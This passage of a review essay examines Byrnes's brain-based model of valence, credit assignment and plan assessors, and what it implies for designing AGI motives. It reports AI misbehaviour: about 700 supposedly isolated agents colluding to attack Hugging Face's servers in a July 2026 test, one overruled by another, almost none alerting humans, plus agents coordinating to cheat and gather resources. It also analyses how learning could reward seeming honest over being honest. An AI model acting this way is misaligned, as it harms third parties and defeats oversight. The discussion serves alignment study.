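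Byrnes replied that something in the cortex must distinguish workable plans from fantasies, because people can tell the two apart. The valence assessor would learn early in life that workable plans are more likely to lead to good outcomes, and would score them higher. It would still give fantasies some value, because they sometimes lead to plans. He added that a fantasy can be rewarding in itself, since thoughts alone can trigger reward. In January 2026 he rewrote this part of the post, thanked Tyre, and called his previous version dubious.

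The reply saves the account but weakens its original explanation. In 2021, the match with the cake concept was supposed to explain why plans beat musings, but now much of that explanation depends on an unidentified signal. The point about rewarding fantasies also raises the wireheading problem, unless the imagined reward is weaker than the real one or fades quickly, which seems true of cake.

Another reader asked why thoughts stay on one subject, since someone thinking about cake could just as easily switch to lying under a weighted blanket, then to something else pleasant, and never get anything done. Byrnes answered that the blanket thought doesn't have much valence. The pleasure comes mostly when you first get under the blanket, and after that your mind wanders. Few experiences are so pleasant that people dwell on them for long without deliberate effort.

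This works well for someone who has already decided to buy the cake, because a decision worth 7 easily beats a blanket worth 2. It works less well for idle musing, where the blanket would win, but minds do wander at that stage. A plan that takes a week is a harder case. The ratchet can hold on to a thought while the person is having it, but something else, such as a memory or a note on the fridge, has to bring the thought back the next morning.

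The Effective Altruism Forum post *social agency* raises a more general doubt. It quotes the cake example, and its author guesses that Byrnes thinks general planning grows out of low-level reflexes, a view the author rejects for humans. That guess doesn't quite match Byrnes's model, in which the reflexes supply the value but not the ability to plan.

### Telling what is real from what is imagined

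Byrnes cites one experiment to support the idea that real-ness depends partly on how strongly a concept is active. Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues published it in 2025 as *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, volunteers in a brain scanner looked at a screen of visual noise that sometimes contained faint diagonal stripes. They had to imagine stripes sloping left or right and then say whether stripes were really there.

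When participants imagined the same stripes they were looking for, they were more likely to report seeing them, even on trials with only noise. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area, reflected the combined strength of what they saw and what they imagined, and it predicted their mistakes from trial to trial. The researchers think that another region, the anterior insula, checks whether this combined signal is above a threshold. An earlier study, Dijkstra and Fleming's *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023), supported the same conclusion. Each participant in that study did only one trial, because people quickly learn to expect real images.

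The strength of activity seems to help the brain decide what is real. But the volunteers were judging whether something was in front of them, while a planner has to judge whether something will happen. The difference matters in Tyre's case because the fantasy of eating cake produces a stronger sensory signal than the trip to the cash machine, so a brain that relied on signal strength alone would prefer the fantasy. The experiment therefore supports the top of the ladder, where the cake is visible, much better than the middle.

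Even for perception, strength may not be the only cue. Dijkstra told Scientific American that people probably wouldn't believe in a pink elephant however vividly they imagined it, and that her group was starting to test the effect of context. The researchers also hadn't yet stimulated the fusiform gyrus to see whether this changes what people take to be real. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) argue that no single cue separates imagination from reality in every case, since imagined scenes can be rich in detail and some images come to mind without effort. They propose a flexible process that combines several cues, which fits Byrnes's decision in January 2026 not to commit to one.

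### How much depends on dopamine

In the 2021 model, dopamine both trains the plan proposer over time and determines within moments whether the current thought continues. Standard TD theories of dopamine include only the training. In these theories, an animal's response to a cue reflects the value it has learned, and dopamine affects the response only by changing that value.

Recent evidence favours a more direct role for dopamine. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) analysed data from animals that had learned to respond to a cue for reward and compared the results with computer models. They concluded that bursts of dopamine influence the response directly as well as through learning, and that a model in which the RPE does both can explain the findings. The ratchet depends on this kind of immediate effect, but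 a rodent responding to a cue is quite different from a person deciding to keep thinking about a bakery.

Some neuroscientists doubt that dopamine carries an RPE. In the interview *Vijay Namboodiri and Ali Mohebi on the evolving story of dopamine's role* (Middlebrooks, 2024), Namboodiri describes an alternative in which dopamine helps animals look back after an important event and work out what caused it. In the RPE theory, animals instead learn forward, from a cue to the reward it predicts. Namboodiri also says that, as far as drug studies can show, some kinds of learning don't need dopamine. Still, he considers the TD account the best established and teaches it to his students.

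If he is right, dopamine would be a poor candidate for the ratchet, which needs a signal that rises as soon as a plan starts to look more promising. But another signal could do the same job, and the revised post, which is written in terms of valence, depends less on dopamine than the original did.

Byrnes no longer stands by much of the detail. The 2021 cake post cites his long dopamine post for the claim that the proposer doesn't maximise future reward. In the dopamine post he wrote that no part of the brain literally performs TD learning, but in his later series he uses something close to it to explain how value spreads to early thoughts. In January 2023 he added a warning that the dopamine post contained important errors. He has since described nearly everything he wrote there about neuroanatomy as "at least partly wrong and sometimes very wrong", and says he can't remember why he believed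 its account of how the brain computes RPE. He still mostly stands by its arguments for why a brain would benefit from several different training signals.

Byrnes writes in the 2021 post that he has no "particularly rigorous model" of this step and will rely on intuition to fill in the rest of the story. He kept that sentence when he rewrote the section in January 2026.

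## What the example suggests for designing an AGI's motivations

The 2021 post leaves open whether anyone can shape an AGI's motives. Byrnes's only suggestion to designers is a half-joking one, that an AGI could have thousands of plan assessors. There could perhaps be one for every word in the dictionary, or one for every point in the internal space where GPT-3, then a leading language model, represented meanings.

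Engineers can't easily read a learned world-model, but they could read an assessor's output and write fixed rules that use it. If one assessor predicted whether a plan involves deceiving someone, a rule could take points off any plan that scored high on it, much as the brainstem takes points off eating when a person feels sick. Training such an assessor is difficult because it learns from corrections, which require a way to determine the right answer afterwards. The body can detect whether the mouth watered, but we have no instrument for measuring whether a plan was kind. If engineers corrected the "kindness" assessor whenever somebody said the word, it would learn to predict talk about kindness.

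Byrnes's more serious proposals all come from later work.

### Why cake is the easy case

Engineers could give an AGI a liking for sugar by copying the brainstem's taste circuit with a chemical sensor, but they would have no such sensor for human flourishing. The AGI would probably learn that concept from reading and store it somewhere in an unlabelled world-model, where the reward code couldn't locate it. Genes can't locate a person's learned concept of prinsesstårta for the same reason.

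Yet people do come to care about such things. Most people want their friends to be happy, though no sense organ detects a friend's happiness the way taste buds detect sweetness. Byrnes worked for years on how this happens and published a tentative answer in his 2024 post *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. His answer again relies on the scorecard.

Suppose a friend burns her hand. One of your assessors has learned from your own burns to predict distress when a pattern in your world-model is active. Thinking about her pain briefly activates part of that pattern, so your scorecard registers distress even though your hand is fine. Another assessor, trained by inborn detectors for things like faces, voices and touch, just as taste trained the one for salivation, indicates that you are thinking about a person. The steering subsystem receives both signals together, and an inborn rule can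 turn them into a reward or a penalty without access to the concept of your friend.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes describes four rewards that he thinks this kind of circuit produces. They depend on whether you regard the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person has a feeling | The other person has a feeling about you |
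|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure is rewarding | Approval Reward: being liked is rewarding |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering is rewarding | Provocation Reward: annoying them is rewarding |

Byrnes would leave the bottom row out of an AGI by fixing the setting at "friend". He thinks sympathy for victims and some planning should be enough for an AGI without spite to stand up to bullies. He is less sure about a side effect. If sympathy works by briefly simulating another person's feelings, an AGI that has never felt a particular emotion may misread people who do.

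The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence about taste. Byrnes calls the reward circuit "putative" and admits that nobody knows the wiring. The hypothalamic cells that drive parenting and sociability in rodents show that inborn social drives exist, but not that they work by simulating feelings.

### Misplaced credit in an AGI

Even with a good reward signal, credit assignment might attach the value to the wrong concept. In the cake example, it could attach to the blue plate that happened to be under every slice instead of to the cake. This problem is worse for an AGI that learns from human approval.

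Suppose the AGI receives a reward of 1 whenever a person is pleased with its answer. It learns by the delta rule again, with a learning rate of 0.5 and both links starting at 0. (These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones.) First, it gives a good, honest answer, which activates two concepts, "being honest" and "coming across as honest". The person is pleased, and the reward raises both links to 0.5. Then the AGI bluffs, and the person believes it and is pleased. Only "coming across as honest" is active, the prediction is 0.5 and the reward is 1, so that link rises to 0.75. Next, the AGI gives an honest answer that sounds evasive, and the person is annoyed. Only "being honest" is active, the prediction is 0.5 and the reward is 0, so that link falls to 0.25.

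Seeing the plate empty a few times would correct the mistake about the plate, but more experience reinforces this one, because the reward does follow appearances. In the *Notes*, Byrnes similarly expects an AGI to learn "coming across as honest" before honesty, since how it comes across helps it predict what the other person will do next, and predictive learning picks up that kind of concept easily.

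### Acting on the desires or on the reward

Byrnes imagines engineers who have built a brain-like AGI but don't know what to put in the slot in their code labelled "reward function". In his December 2025 review, *My AGI safety research*, he described two kinds of plan that might help them, but said that both had severe problems he might never solve.

One approach is to change the AGI's desires directly. In a version Byrnes proposed in 2023, engineers find the pattern in the world-model that corresponds to something like human flourishing and set its valence high. They would be deliberately making the kind of change that the first bite of cake made by accident. They could do the same for following the law or inventing a better solar cell.

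His main worry is that the AGI goes on learning afterwards, which the *Notes* present as a dilemma about whether to keep updating the assessors. If engineers keep supplying new labels for good and bad, the AGI will eventually reach situations, perhaps through technology it has invented, where the labels no longer match what the engineers meant. If they stop, the AGI's concepts will shift as it learns, and a value attached to one idea of flourishing may end up attached to another. The same shift in a person's idea of cake would only change which dessert they like. Byrnes was also uneasy that no animal has had motives of this kind, so there is no experience to draw on. By July 2026 he was much more pessimistic about this plan than about the alternative.

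The alternative is to let the AGI's desires develop on their own and instead design the reward function to give it something like human social instincts. Byrnes argues for this by pointing out that some humans turn out wise and kind. If humans can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AGIs should be able to as well.

But Byrnes's biggest concern in 2025 was that social instincts might produce decent behaviour only in the conditions humans grow up in, among others of roughly equal power who operate at human speed. He argues both sides in the *Notes*. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could devise lies that it couldn't imagine being caught in, so if that picture was all that kept it honest, it would have no reason left to be honest. But he also hates the thought of being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't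 mind, and he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing in public if he is confident that he is right. So he seems to care about seeing himself as an honest person, and that motive could survive a large difference in power. He concludes that such motives can exist but don't arise automatically. His evidence is his own introspection, and he has never had the power that would test it.

The source of such pride therefore matters a great deal to the plan. In Byrnes's example, Bob becomes a proud wine connoisseur. He may admire friends who are keen on wine and want to be like them. Or he may love the taste, come to admire others who share his enthusiasm, and then take pride in being one of them. Byrnes prefers the second route for AGI. An AGI that wanted a particular person's approval would tend to learn whatever gets it, including flattery. One that found confusion unpleasant and understanding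 delightful might come to take pride in working out the truth and telling people about it. Byrnes thinks this is how he became scrupulous about honesty, though he is unsure about the mechanism and admits that the whole arrangement looks convoluted.

As of July 2026, Byrnes's favourite plan is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI" that studies how to protect the world from dangerous superintelligence and discusses the options with people. He writes "I hate it and expect it to fail", partly because people might not believe what it told them, but his other ideas seem worse to him. He next wants to study why human personalities differ, on the theory that the same inborn drives are stronger in some people than in others. If he could work out which strengths produce an honest adult, engineers could try to copy them in an AGI.

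### Other accounts of where values come from

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner start from similar assumptions about the brain but describe the result differently. In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), they argue that rewards strengthen whatever thoughts and actions led to them, and that this builds up many separate influences on behaviour, called shards, each active only in certain contexts. A baby who gets juice by grabbing a pouch in front of it first acquires a tendency to grab pouches, which later develops into a shard that can favour plans for getting juice. A taste for prinsesstårta would then be a shard that becomes active near bakeries and on birthdays.

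The cake post is compatible with this, since Byrnes says he has the goal at least when he is thinking about it. The two views differ more in the hopes they encourage. If an AGI's values are a coalition of shards, engineers may not need to specify one perfect goal, as long as some of the shards involve caring about people. This depends on the coalition lasting. In the *Notes*, Byrnes considers an AGI that wants both to maximise pleasure and to respect social norms. It might never break a norm, but gradually shift the norms until they permitted what it wanted all along. Byrnes answers that an AGI with foresight that valued the norms would notice the drift and object to it. He no longer thinks the problem is unsolvable in principle, but he doesn't know how strong each motive would have to be.

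Beren Millidge departs further from the cake example. In *The computational anatomy of human values* (2023), he argues that human values are mainly linguistic concepts that people learn from the language and culture around them, and that these concepts then acquire valence by association. This account fits debt and justice much better than cake. It is also more hopeful for AI safety, because a system trained on human writing would already have the relevant concepts. One could reply from Byrnes's model that having a concept isn't the same as being moved by it, since a con artist may understand honesty perfectly well. Rodents also look after their young without language, so at least some concern for others has another source. But Millidge's account does include valence, so the disagreement is mainly about how much inborn reactions shape values once a person can talk.

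Seth Herd, whose computer model of decision-making Byrnes cites, points out that people do many things out of habit, without evaluating them at the time, such as taking the usual road to work on a day off. If an AGI had such habits, good scores on its plans wouldn't guarantee good behaviour, because some of its actions would never be scored. Byrnes can answer that valence shaped the habit while it was forming and that a person can usually interrupt it. That may be enough when someone drives to the wrong place, but it is less reassuring for a system that acts much faster than anyone can supervise.

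One could also object that valence isn't what people mean by values. A smoker may crave a cigarette but value being a non-smoker, and if valence is whatever attracts the person at that moment, the cigarette has the higher valence. Byrnes answers that thoughts about oneself have valence too. "Having a cigarette" may be attractive while "being someone who smokes" is not, and the second thought can lead the smoker to plan to throw the packet away. This is why pride has such a large part in his recent proposals. His answer explains how people can disown a desire, but it doesn't show that what they endorse is good, since people can also be proud of cruelty.

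### Neuroscientists who draw a similar lesson

Some neuroscientists also think AI safety should learn from how the brain controls its own learning. Adam Marblestone, who wrote the Asterisk essay, adopts Byrnes's division between the two subsystems. He argues that a learning machine can learn almost anything and that the steering subsystem determines what it is trained to learn, so the most useful lessons for alignment may come from studying how that subsystem trains the rest of the brain. His support isn't independent, though, because Byrnes thanks him as a collaborator and test reader in his 2025 review.

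Anthony Zador, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, argued in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that genes encode most animal behaviour, whereas Byrnes emphasises how much the brain learns from scratch. In The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026), Zador argues that in biological brains a small set of wants has lasting control over a much larger cognitive system, and that AI developers should learn from this.

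His example is an incident from July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposedly isolated, were taking a cybersecurity test when they found ways to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of another company, Hugging Face. One agent wrote, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but went back to work when another urged it to continue. A few agents withdrew, and almost none tried to alert a human. Zador says the agents knew the attack was harmful but didn't care. By his definition, a system knows an action is harmful if it represents that fact internally, and cares if the fact changes what it does.

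This resembles the state Byrnes was in before his first slice, when he believed the cake would be delicious but his plan assessors predicted little. The incident is good evidence that an AI can represent a rule without following it, but weaker evidence for the remedy. People have a hypothalamus and still join mobs they know are wrong, and some of the agents did walk away, which on Zador's definition means they cared. Hunger, like cake, is also an easy case because the body can measure its remaining energy, whereas it can't measure harm to somebody else's servers.

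### Whether AGI will resemble a brain

Zador applies the lesson to language models, but Byrnes doesn't expect AGI to come from them. He thinks human intelligence depends on a fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, that this algorithm is different from language models and more powerful, and that someone will eventually work it out or reinvent it. Byrnes (2026) keeps this premise in his annual review, *My AGI safety research*. He regards brain-like AGI as closer to the programs that learned Atari games and Go through reward in the 2010s than to the language models of the 2020s.

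In December 2025 Byrnes guessed that language models would level off before reaching AGI, though he conceded that they hadn't done so yet. They didn't level off in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe coding agents that do hours of software work, a model that can hack about as well as a nation state, and groups of agents that coordinated to cheat on tasks and obtain resources. These writers are campaigning against superintelligence and choose their examples accordingly, but The Transmitter's account of July is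 much the same.

None of this strictly refutes Byrnes. He predicted that language models would become "ever-more-amazing tools", and by AGI he means something like a new intelligent species that could run the world by itself. A proof produced with a mathematician fits that prediction. The July attack fits it less well, because tools don't normally attack a company for several days without being asked to. His definition of AGI is also so demanding that language models could transform science and much of the economy without proving him wrong.

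Byrnes has continued the argument in 2026, and two of his post titles state his position: *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (reinforcement learning) and *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. If he is right about the first point, the cake example is a poor guide to today's models, because they would have picked up most of their apparent motives by imitating people who already had them. Millidge's account, in which values come largely through language, would then describe these models better than Byrnes's does. But the more developers train them on reward, the more it matters which concept gets credit for the reward.

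Byrnes also thinks some people should prepare for brain-like AGI even if he is wrong about language models. Nobody knows for certain which kind of algorithm will lead to AGI, and far fewer safety researchers are preparing for the brain-like kind. AI progress in 2026 makes brain-like AGI less likely to come first, but it could also make brain-like AGI arrive sooner, because AI systems that can prove the Riemann hypothesis may be able to help work out how the cortex learns.
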